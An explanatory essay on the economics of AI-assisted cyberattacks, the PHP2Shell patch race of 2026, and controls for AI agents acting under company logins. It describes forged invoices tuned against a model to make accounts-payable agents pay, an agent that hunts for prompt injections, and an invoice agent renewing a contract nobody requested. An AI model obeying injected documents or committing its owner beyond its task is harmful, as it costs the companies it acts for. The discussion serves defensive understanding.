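AI's effect on the cost of an attack is easier to measure than the number of recent break-ins it caused, which is still unknown. That cost has long protected most people with poor security, because a skilled attacker's time was too expensive to spend on them.

### Why most people escaped

Close to two billion people used the internet in 2010, many without basic precautions, yet only a small fraction seemed to be harmed each year. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) explained this by how an attacker's costs grow with the number of targets. Herley called spam scalable because a campaign costs almost the same however many people receive the email. A targeted attack is not scalable in this sense, because it needs new work for each victim.

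One spam campaign sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the spammers only broke even, each email cost them less than a thousandth of a cent. Even at the minimum wage, an attacker who spent an hour on each victim would reach only 386 people for the same money. To compete, that attacker has to find victims worth far more than average, and few such people exist. Herley put the share of Americans with above-average wealth at under 2 percent.

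The same reasoning explains why attackers leave many obvious weaknesses unused. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into that person's bank account, but finding the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

Labour could limit attackers even after the technical work was done. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) recounts how two criminals used a script to collect more than 100,000 working credentials for private code stores. They ranked the organisations by the popularity of their websites and began with Uber, which they broke into in 2016. They had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, so the remaining organisations escaped even though the criminals already had access to their code stores.

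### The attacker's cost condition

An attack makes financial sense only if the average gain exceeds the cost. Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, stresses that the average must include failed attempts, and that the cost must include finding victims and turning access into money. For a single target, an attacker who wants money should go ahead when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is the gain from a success and c is the cost of attacking that target.

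Suppose an attack succeeds 1 percent of the time. If an expert's work on each target costs $2,000, the attack is worthwhile only against targets that would yield more than $200,000. If an agent does the same work for $20, that threshold falls to $2,000.

*Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) rearranges the condition to find the share of attacks a defender must stop to make attacking unprofitable, which is 1 − c/V. A shop with $10,000 to lose must stop 80 percent of attempts when each costs the attacker $2,000, and 99.8 percent when each costs $20. If the cost fell from $2,000 to $20, a shop that stops 90 percent of attempts would become worth attacking even though its security had not changed.

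Many small organisations have relied on this condition without calculating it. A firm that considered itself too obscure to attack may well have been right, but only because attackers' time was expensive, which the firm could not control.

Obscurity also made good targets hard to pick out. In Herley's example, one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed. The attacker must find a visible feature that is 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else. If attacks become cheap enough that one success in 1,000 is sufficient, the same formula requires a feature only ten times as common, so the attacker can select targets less carefully.

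The number of attackers may also grow. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper about organisations whose security lags behind, argues that AI can coach people through technical steps they could not manage alone.

### What an attack costs now

The best figures from a real campaign come from the security company NorForge, whose findings Reuters published in October 2026. Colliander (2026) reports in *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* that a lone Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Most were online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Within about three weeks, the agents had broken into the sites of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere and the appliance brand SharkNinja. Herley once illustrated the shortage of attackers by imagining 1,000 internet users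 for each one, and this hacker tried more targets than that in under a month.

The campaign cost an estimated $5,000, according to Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026). That is roughly $4 per site tried and $50 per company breached. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) gives $50 as the price of each attack, but 1,200 attacks at that price would have cost $60,000. With a success rate of around 8 percent, breaching a shop had to be worth only about $50 to the hacker to justify an attempt. The $5,000 estimate seems to cover the use of AI models but not the hacker's own time.

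According to Cross's *AI Agents Breach 100+ Firms for $50 Each, NorForge Reports* (2026), NorForge concluded that smaller online shops had become financially viable targets for the first time. The costs support this conclusion, but what the hacker gained is unknown. The agents left themselves ways back into the sites, apparently so that the hacker could steal customers' card details later. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) reports that Reuters could not determine whether the break-ins had led to any theft of data.

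Success rates vary a great deal between campaigns. CybersecAsia's *Autonomous AI agent scans 460 targets, exposes hacking infrastructure after error* (2026) describes another case, in which an agent scanned more than 460 targets and broke into at least three, a rate of under 1 percent. At the same $4 per target, each break-in would have cost about $600.

Laboratory tests usually measure one step of an attack, and their prices are easy to misread. In April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported on Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The run that found the most serious flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search took about 1,000 runs, cost just under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

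*When Success Rates Mislead*, by Irregular, which tests the hacking skills of AI models, recommends dividing the cost of all runs by the number of successes. In its example, a model solved a cryptography challenge in only 1.7 percent of runs. Each run cost $3.81, so even at that rate a success cost only about $224.

Four other tests show how much the price depends on the task. *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) covers agents that look for four common types of flaw in packages for Node.js, a system for running JavaScript programs. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) introduces CVE-GENIE, which recreates attacks on publicly disclosed flaws, and *FORGE* (2026) summarises CVE-GENIE's results. *DoGNAVY-Exploit* (2026) compares several models on a set of 869 flaws. In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*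 (2026), Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview turn Windows patches into exploits that give an ordinary user full control of the machine.

| Task | Cost of model use | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Check a Node.js package and try to exploit it | $0.09 per package | *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection* |
| Recreate a disclosed flaw | $2.77 per flaw; 51% of 841 recreated | *FORGE* |
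| Exploit a known flaw | $53 per success with GLM-5.2, $116 with GLM-5.3, $239 with GPT-5.5 | *DoGNAVY-Exploit* |
| Move through a network and exploit a patched flaw | $965 per success | Irregular |
| Gain full control of Windows from an ordinary account | About $2,000 per success | Xiao and colleagues |

The two GLM models, which are Chinese and which anyone can download, produced more exploits per dollar than GPT-5.5. They ran in a framework that the researchers had built for the purpose, so the models alone may not explain the difference.

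An attacker can reuse a $2,000 exploit on every machine that lacks the patch, so across 1,000 machines it costs $2 per target. But Xiao and colleagues point out that in a real campaign the attacker also has to find those machines, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

A human expert is sometimes cheaper than an AI model, at least by one calculation. In April, *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (2026) estimated the cost of taking over The Last Ones, the simulated company network that Mythos Preview took over in 3 of 10 attempts. It put the model's cost at $2,900 to $3,500 per success, against $1,750 to $2,625 for an expert who needed 14 hours. But if the expert needed 20 hours, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800. The institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. If each attempt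 cost the same as before, the cost per success fell by half, to around $1,450 to $1,750.

### The effect of repeated attempts

If an attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chances of another, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

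1 − (1 − p)^n

At p = 0.1 percent, this is about 10 percent after 100 attempts, 63 percent after 1,000 and 95 percent after 3,000.

Suppose a fraudster sends one forged invoice to each of 1,000 companies that use an agent like the manufacturer's accounts-payable agent, and each agent has a 0.1 percent chance of paying it. (The rate is invented; measured rates for current models range from well below this to far above it.) The fraudster has a 63 percent chance of at least one payment, and on average one company pays. If each invoice is for £4,180, like the packaging supplier's, the average takings are £4.18 per email. The fraud is worth trying if finding a supplier's name, copying its invoice and sending the email cost less than that. An hour of a person's time would cost more, but an agent might do the work for less.

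A thousand invoices sent to the manufacturer alone would have the same 63 percent chance by this formula. But they would fill the mailbox, and a clerk would probably notice. Spreading the attempts over many companies hides them, because each company receives only one odd invoice.

The arithmetic also helps the defender. If the manufacturer adds an independent check that stops 90 percent of the fraudulent payments its agent would have made, the chance that an attempt succeeds falls from 0.1 to 0.01 percent. A thousand attempts then have about a 10 percent chance of success, and the fraudster needs ten times as many to get back to 63 percent. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) generalises this to multiple defences. If they fail independently, the chance of getting through all of them is the product of their failure rates. Each added defence therefore multiplies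 the number of attempts an attacker needs, so a modest number of them can offset an enormous increase in attacks.

### When attempts are not independent

Lohn observes that when worms and other automated attacks repeatedly try the same target, the attempts typically all fail or all succeed, because each uses the same technique. The 0.1 percent in the invoice example could mean that every agent has a small chance of obeying the invoice each time, or that one agent in 1,000 always obeys and the others never do. In the second case, sending the same invoice to one company 1,000 times would achieve no more than sending it once.

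Tests of AI models show a mixture of the two. When Xiao and colleagues gave Mythos Preview 50 attempts at each of 18 patched Firefox flaws, it triggered seven of them every time. An attacker needs only one attempt at any of those seven, while another 1,000 attempts at a flaw that is beyond the model would only waste money. An average success rate across all 18 describes neither case well, and using it in the formula could overstate the benefit of repeated attempts.

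AI may make attempts more varied. An agent can reword an invoice or try another route into a network after a failure, whereas a worm repeats itself. An agent can also learn from earlier attempts, and attempts that build on earlier ones succeed sooner than independent ones. If an attacker has a 10 percent chance of getting past each of three defences, beating all three in the same attempt takes 1,000 attempts on average. By Lohn's formula, an attacker who keeps each defence broken after beating it once needs only about 27. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one AI model saved time and money by using progress a different model had already made.

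Detection limits this kind of learning, because each failed attempt may expose the attacker. In Lohn's example, 100,000 attackers each face 15 defences that take an average of 20 attempts each to break, and each attempt has a 5 percent chance of being detected. The chance that even one attacker gets through unnoticed is under 5 percent, and doubling the detection rate cuts it to around one in 100 million. This assumes that the defender repairs everything the attacker broke as soon as it discovers the intrusion. A small firm may have far fewer than 15 defences and nobody reading the alerts.

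#### One injection, many copies

Companies that use the same model share its weaknesses. Suppose 1,000 companies have accounts-payable agents built on one model, and the forged invoice again has a 0.1 percent chance of working on each. If the agents respond independently, about one of them pays. If they all respond identically, there is a 99.9 percent chance that none pays and a 0.1 percent chance that all 1,000 do. The average is one payment in both cases, but identical responses make it much more likely that many companies lose money at once.

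The fraudster can also improve those odds by practising on the model first and sending only a wording that works. If wordings succeed once in 1,000 tries, the fraudster can do the 1,000 or so tries once and then send the successful wording to every target company. This makes a targeted attack close to what Herley calls a scalable one.

Searching for attacks can be cheap. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) describes a system in which one agent searches for prompt injections that work on others. Building the system's collection of strategies cost about $20 in model use, on top of a Claude Code subscription.

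In practice, copies of a model don't behave identically. Companies give their agents different standing instructions and tools, and a model may give different responses to the same text. An attack that works on one model may also fail on another. *Agent Against Agent* notes that this often happens with attacks developed through reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a particular model. But models from different developers share some weaknesses. Anbiaee and colleagues found that three models from different companies chose an attacker's exact copy of a tool every time.

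When many companies share a weakness, a single repair can protect them all. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, which protected every customer at once. Bianco, in *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, argues that when defenders identify an attacker's tool or method, they can share the details and block it everywhere. A fraudster who sends the same wording to thousands of companies has more chances to succeed, but somebody is also more likely to recognise the attack and report it. This argument depends on companies sharing what they find, and Bianco's article appeared on the website of Splunk, which sells security-monitoring software.

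### Costs that remain

Breaking in is only part of the attacker's work. According to Herley's 2016 paper, banks can reverse most transfers once somebody discovers the fraud. Thieves therefore recruit money mules, who receive the stolen money and send it on in an irreversible form. A mule is useful only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. Stealing bank passwords already took little effort, so the supply of mules limited the business more than the supply of passwords did.

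The fraudster who forges the invoice has the same problem. The agent may send the money without human help, but the fraudster still needs an account to receive it and a way to empty that account before the manufacturer complains.

The cost condition can include this work. If cashing out costs m for each successful theft, an attack is worthwhile when p × (V − m) > c, or when V is greater than m + c/p. In the earlier invented example, p was 1 percent and c was $20, so the smallest worthwhile target was $2,000. If laundering the money costs $5,000 per theft, that minimum rises to $7,000. Even if AI made break-ins free, targets worth less than $5,000 would not be worth attacking.

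The value of what attackers steal may also fall as they steal more of it. Herley argued in 2010 that when money mules are scarce, a larger supply of stolen bank credentials only lowers their price. If agents break into ten times as many shops, criminals may not be able to use all the extra card details.

*Ransomware 3.0* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that smaller victims who were once unprofitable could become worth extorting. Its laboratory prototype used a language model to run a ransomware attack from start to finish for about $0.70. That price covers only the model's work during the attack. A criminal still has to collect and launder the ransom, and often negotiate it, although a model could probably write much of the correspondence.

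Some attacks avoid these costs. A thief who steals access to a language model can use it directly, and a spy wants information rather than money. When break-ins take less labour, these attackers hit more victims almost immediately.

Defenders' costs are falling too. *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026) tested AI agents on a practice network. The models cost $72 to $149 per configuration, compared with an estimated $1,200 to $2,400 for a junior human tester. The network was deliberately vulnerable, and a human tester would also explain how to fix the problems, but a small firm that could not pay for a penetration test might now be able to afford a basic one.

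The firm then has to act on the results, and AI has reduced the cost of that work less. In *Security Stagflation*, Atkinson cites the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition for systems that find and repair flaws automatically. The systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per completed task, but produced patches for only 11. People still had to check each patch, make sure it didn't break anything else, and get it installed.

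## The assumption that there is time to patch and respond

A patch protects a system only after it is installed, and the usual way of handling flaws allows weeks for installation. A researcher finds a flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor writes a patch while few other people know about the flaw, then releases it with a public notice. Each customer tests the patch on a few machines, checks that nothing has broken, and installs it on the rest over the following weeks.

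The weeks between a patch's release and its installation are safe only if attackers need longer than that to write an exploit. For the flaws that attackers choose to exploit, this is often no longer true. Mandiant's average time-to-exploit is negative, meaning that exploitation begins, on average, before the patch is released. The organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to patch.

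### How a patch reveals the flaw

Suppose a very long file name can make the hypothetical file-transfer server run a stranger's commands. The vendor's programmers add a line that rejects names of more than 255 characters. An attacker who compares the old and new versions of the software can find that line, even if the vendor's notice didn't mention file names. The attacker can infer from it that the old version accepted longer names, that this was dangerous, and what kind of request would reach the faulty code.

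Comparing the patched and unpatched versions of a program is easiest when the source code is public. If the vendor supplies only the compiled program, the form that a machine runs, attackers can use tools that match the unchanged parts and list the differences.

Attackers used to lose time because a skilled person had to read through an update's changes, which may number in the hundreds and are mostly unrelated to security. They then had to find an input that reached the faulty line and gave them control of the machine instead of crashing it. A language model can do much of the reading, and an agent can draft, test and revise an exploit for hours unattended. Xiao and colleagues had Claude Mythos Preview do this with Windows patches, and exploit_agent did it continuously with popular web applications.

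Vendors can't prevent this by writing vaguer notices, because the information is in the patch, which an attacker can usually download like any other customer.

### Exposed days

An organisation is exposed from the first exploitation of a flaw until it installs the patch. If it installs the patch P days after release and the time-to-exploit is T days, it is exposed for P − T days, or not at all if P is less than T. The table shows the result for some invented cases.

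| Exploitation begins | Organisation installs the patch | Exposed days |
|---|---|---|
| 60 days after release | 43 days after release | 0 |
| 5 days after release | 43 days after release | 38 |
| 5 days after release | 1 day after release | 0 |
| 7 days before release | 43 days after release | 50 |
| 7 days before release | 1 day after release | 8 |
| 7 days before release | Immediately | 7 |

When exploitation starts seven days before a patch is released, installing the patch one day after release instead of 43 cuts an organisation's exposure from 50 days to eight. Prompt patching is therefore still worthwhile, but it cannot remove the first seven days, when there is no patch to install.

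The formula unrealistically treats every exposed day as equally dangerous. Before a patch is released, perhaps one espionage group knows about the flaw and uses it sparingly. Afterwards, anyone can study the patch to find the flaw, so an ordinary firm may face more danger in the week after release than in the week before.

### A growing backlog

The formula also covers only one patch at a time. Suppose 50 urgent fixes arrive every week and an IT department can test and install 40. The backlog grows by 10 a week, or 520 in a year. If the department works in order of arrival, a fix that arrives at the end of the year waits 13 weeks while the 520 ahead of it are installed. Raising capacity to 50 a week would stop the backlog growing but leave the 520 in place. To clear those within another year, the department would have to install 60 a week, 50% more than it can now.

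The department would do better to fix the most dangerous flaws first. Josh Bressers of the security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 by mid-November and knew of real attacks on 1,363 of them, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). At that rate, attackers would exploit about 35 of the 2,600 flaws that the department has to fix in a year, fewer than one a week. The true number would probably be higher, since these fixes are all urgent, but the department could still handle it easily if it knew which ones to choose. Automated patch comparison makes the choice harder. Attackers used to ignore many flaws because an exploit would have taken too much work. When an agent does that work, attackers' past choices are a weaker guide to which flaws they will exploit.

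Patching takes less work than the number of disclosed flaws suggests. Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, but one Windows update can fix hundreds at once. An IT department's workload depends more on how many separate products it has to update and how likely each update is to break something.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on around 70 percent of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency patches for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger take control of a web server.

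The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that one flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory a request may use. If a request reached the limit at exactly the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use the resulting corruption to run code. The other flaw could leave PHP pointing to memory that belonged to an earlier request.

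A PHP developer had noticed the first signs of the memory-limit problem in 2024, when nobody knew how to exploit it. The security team drafted several fixes, but each had a serious drawback, such as breaking existing websites or requiring changes to many third-party extensions. The team decided by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stalled and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure".

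AI-assisted research showed how dangerous the flaw was. On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to use it to run code on a server. OpenAI reported the same underlying fault that day, and the security firm Wiz sent its own report on 24 August. In *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today*, Krebs (2026) reports that Wiz described the exploit as a chain of steps "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve" and said that advanced AI models had made it much easier to build.

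#### The leak

PHP's maintainers planned to publish the patches on 22 October. They gave the patches early to large hosting companies and software distributors under an embargo, an agreement to keep the matter secret until the release. At around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online. A forum user later admitted breaking the embargo by accident, unaware of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*.

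Two companies made matters worse. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit, and copies spread after Calif deleted it. PHP's maintainers brought the release forward by a day but couldn't publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix. Early on 21 October, the distributor Chainguard released software containing the fix before PHP released the official patches. Attackers could then compare the compiled versions while most PHP users had no patch to install. Chainguard did not respond to Greig's questions about this.

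Security agencies told organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline (Kelly, 2026, *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities*). Many took them offline. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*). In the UK, 32 government services went offline, mostly as a precaution, according to a count relayed in *PHP2Shell was exploited before the patch shipped* (Dowling, 2026).

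Some of the delay in patching came from missing information rather than testing. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators who spent the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update, and how to tell whether it had worked. PHP may be inside a forgotten marketing site or a device that nobody thinks of as a web server. Many sites had no patch to install because PHP's maintainers fixed only version 8.2 and later. Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

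#### Many attempts and few break-ins

Attackers had started before the leak. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first known attempts to 17 October, four days before the release. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The US government gave federal agencies until 29 October to install the patches. By the formula above, an agency that met the deadline was exposed for up to 12 days.

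Once the flaws were public, many people expected a wave of break-ins. On the day of the release, Greig (2026) wrote in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities* that most attackers could use AI to create a working exploit in under an hour. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, counted millions of attempts to exploit the flaws, but officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan knew of none that had succeeded by 22 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell 'more complicated than expected to exploit', BSI says*). The security company watchTowr saw attackers using various exploits written with AI, all of which had failed.

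Some early reports of "exploitation" therefore described only attempts. The security company Sophos announced a successful attack and then retracted the claim (Greig, 2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*). Dozens of experts told Greig on 23 October that no attempt had worked, and that most published exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*).

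On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security company GreyNoise had seen at least six successful exploitations of the bug. Another company, Dream, said a suspected Chinese group had breached servers affiliated with the US government. According to Dream, the group had adapted PHP2Shell to one make of firewall, with separate settings for different versions, but still needed a second flaw to gain full control.

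#### Why the predicted disaster did not happen

Whittaker gives much of the credit to the embargo, which largely held until the last two days and let the biggest hosting companies prepare. The security researcher Troy Hunt doubts that the response explains the outcome. In *Weekly Update 527* (Hunt, 2026), he points out that a huge number of neglected sites never received a patch, and that criminals would have broken into them if the flaws had been easy to exploit.

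Hunt's argument better explains the neglected sites, since advance patches can't have protected servers that never got them. The embargo may still have helped, because attackers with the skill to adapt the exploit might have gone after the large hosts if those had been unpatched. If Dream's account is correct, the exploit needs different settings for each system, which makes it poorly suited to mass attacks. That may also explain why a capable group could succeed while millions of automated attempts failed.

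The case is therefore a poor example of AI reducing the safe period to an hour. Comparing old and new code may have shown attackers where the fault was, but it did not give most of them a working exploit within days. The next flaw may take far fewer steps to exploit.

Organisations that had worked through the night in October also had to update again. Two days after the release, details of another PHP flaw became public (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*), and users waited about four weeks for a fix. On 19 November the maintainers patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

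### The 90-day deadline

Many researchers give a vendor 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish this practice. The deadline puts pressure on vendors that would otherwise leave reports unanswered. The practice also rests on the assumption that attackers are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime.

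PHP2Shell weakens the assumption that there is time to patch. For two years nobody had found a way to exploit the memory-limit problem, and then three organisations reported it within two weeks. The timing was partly explained by Calif auditing PHP under a programme run by OpenAI while researchers were examining the same code. But criminals can choose the same code too, and their tools are improving. If several people are likely to find a flaw at about the same time, keeping it secret for 90 days gives criminals a long time to find it too.

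A shorter deadline helps when a vendor is ignoring a report, but it could have made things worse in PHP's case because the fix was difficult. PHP's maintainers took 71 days from Calif's report to the release, even though the fix was the top priority for the foundation's security staff, who eventually worked through weekends. If Calif had published after 30 days, attackers would have had the details on 10 September with no patch available.

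The embargo involves a similar compromise. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* defends the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that indicate how widely a recipient may share information, and argues that rushing to publish first leaves everyone exposed. But each additional hosting company or distributor that gets a patch early could leak it, even through carelessness, which is how the PHP embargo was broken.

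### Too many reports

AI has also made it easy to write a report that looks like a serious discovery. In *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a member of the team says that between 1 July and mid-October it published 15 flaws and closed 106 reports that were duplicates, did not describe vulnerabilities or could not be reproduced. The team rejected about seven reports for every flaw it published, and still had a backlog.

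Daubois explains that ruling out a crash that doesn't reproduce takes as long as confirming a real one. Someone may spend a few minutes submitting a model's unchecked output, and a volunteer then spends an afternoon checking it. The problem extends beyond PHP. GitHub, which reviews security notices for many open-source projects, now takes weeks to review some of them, so a project that relies on it for a vulnerability's catalogue number (CVE) may have to wait.

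A backlog of unread vulnerability reports is the same problem as a backlog of uninstalled patches, but at an earlier stage and potentially more dangerous. An IT department knows which patches it hasn't installed, but a maintainer with 100 unread reports doesn't know whether one of them describes another flaw like PHP2Shell. The PHP team now uses an OpenAI system to test whether reported exploits work, group duplicates and suggest which reports to read first, though a person still makes every final decision.

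### Fixes written by AI

So far, AI has been less successful at repairing flaws than at finding them. This matters because having AI write the repairs is the obvious remedy if it finds flaws faster than people can repair them. The systems in the AI Cyber Challenge patched fewer flaws than they found. In *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, says that AI is not quite as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them.

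A patch is harder to get right than an exploit because it has to stop every version of the attack without breaking the program's legitimate behaviour, including behaviour the maintainers never tested. An exploit only has to work once, on a machine the attacker has chosen, and the attacker can see whether it does. In 2024, PHP's developers had several candidate fixes but could not decide which websites and extensions to risk breaking. A model that could draft a dozen more fixes would not have settled that question.

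AI could help more with routine fixes, such as adding a missing length check, and with writing tests to catch side effects. This would leave experienced maintainers more time for hard cases. But somebody has to review the result, and PHP's team requires a person to write or review every patch. If AI makes drafting ten times faster and review takes as long as before, patches will pile up waiting for review.

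### The cost of haste

In November 2026, a run of outages raised the question of whether hurried patching was itself causing damage. On 11 November a failure interrupted Microsoft's email and other office services around the world. Two days later a fault in the Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) had outages the following week.

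Grantham-Philips and colleagues, reporting for the Associated Press, found no evidence that AI or an attack had caused them. The companies and the government said the outages were unconnected to one another or to any cyberattack, and Microsoft specifically ruled out AI and agents as the cause of its own. (Attackers did breach an unclassified CIA system that month, but that was a separate incident.)

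There is also limited evidence that hurried patching caused the outages. The evidence is strongest for the NSA. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had left some systems unable to "come back up". The NSA said only that its network went down during scheduled maintenance, which could be a less detailed description of the same event. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, well before PHP2Shell. JPMorgan blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, but neither linked its outage to a security patch.

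The Straits Times, carrying a Reuters report, went further and described the surge in patches as a likely major factor in outages. The experts it quoted gave a plausible explanation but no evidence about particular outages. Yuval Itzchakov, of the security company A Security, said that emergency patches often go into core systems within hours, without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

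An organisation that has just received an urgent patch must therefore weigh the risk of installing it too soon against the risk of waiting. In the earlier example, an extra day of testing increases the exposure only from eight days to nine, but that day may carry more risk than the previous seven because attacks may be most frequent just after the release, as they were with PHP2Shell. A common compromise is to update a small group of machines first, watch them for a few hours, and then update the rest. This can miss faults that take months to appear, as Microsoft's hidden defect did.

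Automatic updates remove most of the delay, and for a small firm with no IT staff they are probably the best choice. They can't help servers running unsupported versions of software, such as the old versions of PHP that many sites still use. They also install a malicious release as quickly as a genuine one. The unauthorised version of Cline was available for only about eight hours, so a developer who waited a day before updating would have avoided it.

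### Protection before a patch exists

During the first seven days of exposure in the model, defenders need measures that work without a patch. The simplest is to disconnect the system, as many website owners did in October. This is effective but expensive, and a hospital or payment service can rarely stay offline for a week.

Filtering traffic is a less drastic measure. Krebs reports that Cloudflare added rules to block PHP2Shell attacks at 03:02 UTC on 21 October, the day of the official release. Such rules can protect many websites within minutes, even if their owners have never heard of the flaw. But a rule has to recognise the attack and may miss one that triggers the same fault in a different way, so owners still need the patch. Filtering also doesn't protect servers whose traffic doesn't pass through the filter.

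Organisations can prepare in more lasting ways by keeping a list of what they run and separating systems so that a break-in at one doesn't open the others. If the company's public website can't reach the accounts-payable database, a flaw in PHP puts the website at risk but not the suppliers' bank details. Separation works equally well against flaws nobody has discovered yet.

The last line of defence is to react quickly when an attacker gets in. A team that reads its alerts in the morning is too slow for the fastest ARTEX intrusions. Security software can instead cut off a suspicious machine or suspend an account automatically, but it will also act on false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and the software wrongly flags each one about once every 1,000 days. That makes ten false alarms a day, or 300 a month. If the company has one real intrusion a month, the software will disconnect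 300 uncompromised machines for each compromised one.

Whether that is acceptable depends on the machine. Cutting off a clerk's laptop for ten minutes is a nuisance, but cutting off the server that runs a bank's payments could cause an outage like the one JPMorgan's customers suffered in November. A company can therefore let the software act alone on machines where a mistake does little harm and is easy to reverse, and keep a person on call day and night for the rest.

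## The assumption that an authorised account acts for its owner, and the controls that replace it

Patching and fast response help keep intruders out, but they don't stop an authorised account from paying a forged invoice.

Three assumptions that office security has long relied on fail with AI agents: that actions taken under a valid login are what the account's owner wants, that a document is harmless until someone runs it, and that a person who approves an action has checked it.

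### A valid login shows its owner's intent

A login proves only that somebody presented the right secret. Companies could treat it as evidence of the owner's intent because the secret usually belonged to one person, who knew what they were doing and could explain it afterwards, and because software with a login behaved predictably.

An agent's login is weaker evidence that the account is acting for its owner, because the agent's next action depends on whatever it has just read. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for company security teams, gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice agent notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's permissions, but renewing the subscription commits the company to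 a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a case involving an attacker. A company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments through the agent. This is another example of the confused deputy problem. The audit logs make the attack harder to notice because they attribute every action to a trusted agent.

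#### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

*Back to the Future*, a post from the US standards agency NIST, says that people commonly give an agent their own password and that this destroys accountability. If the accounts-payable agent used the clerk's login, the manufacturer couldn't tell from its logs which of them had scheduled a payment. If the agent has its own identity, the manufacturer can log its actions as the agent's own, taken on the clerk's behalf, and can revoke its access without locking out the clerk.

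The agent's credentials should also be narrow and expire soon. OpenAI recommends issuing them in two steps. When the clerk asks the agent to process the day's invoices, the company's identity system creates a token for that task that records who asked, which agent is doing the work and what the work is. The harness then exchanges this token for narrower ones, each valid briefly for one system and one type of action. One token might let the agent read new messages in the supplier mailbox for an hour. The harness keeps the tokens out of the model's context, so a hijacked model can't leak them to an attacker.

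To make stolen tokens less useful, NIST points to methods such as Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, in which a program must prove with each request that it also holds a secret key. This would hinder thieves who copy an agent's token to their own computer, unless they also copy the key.

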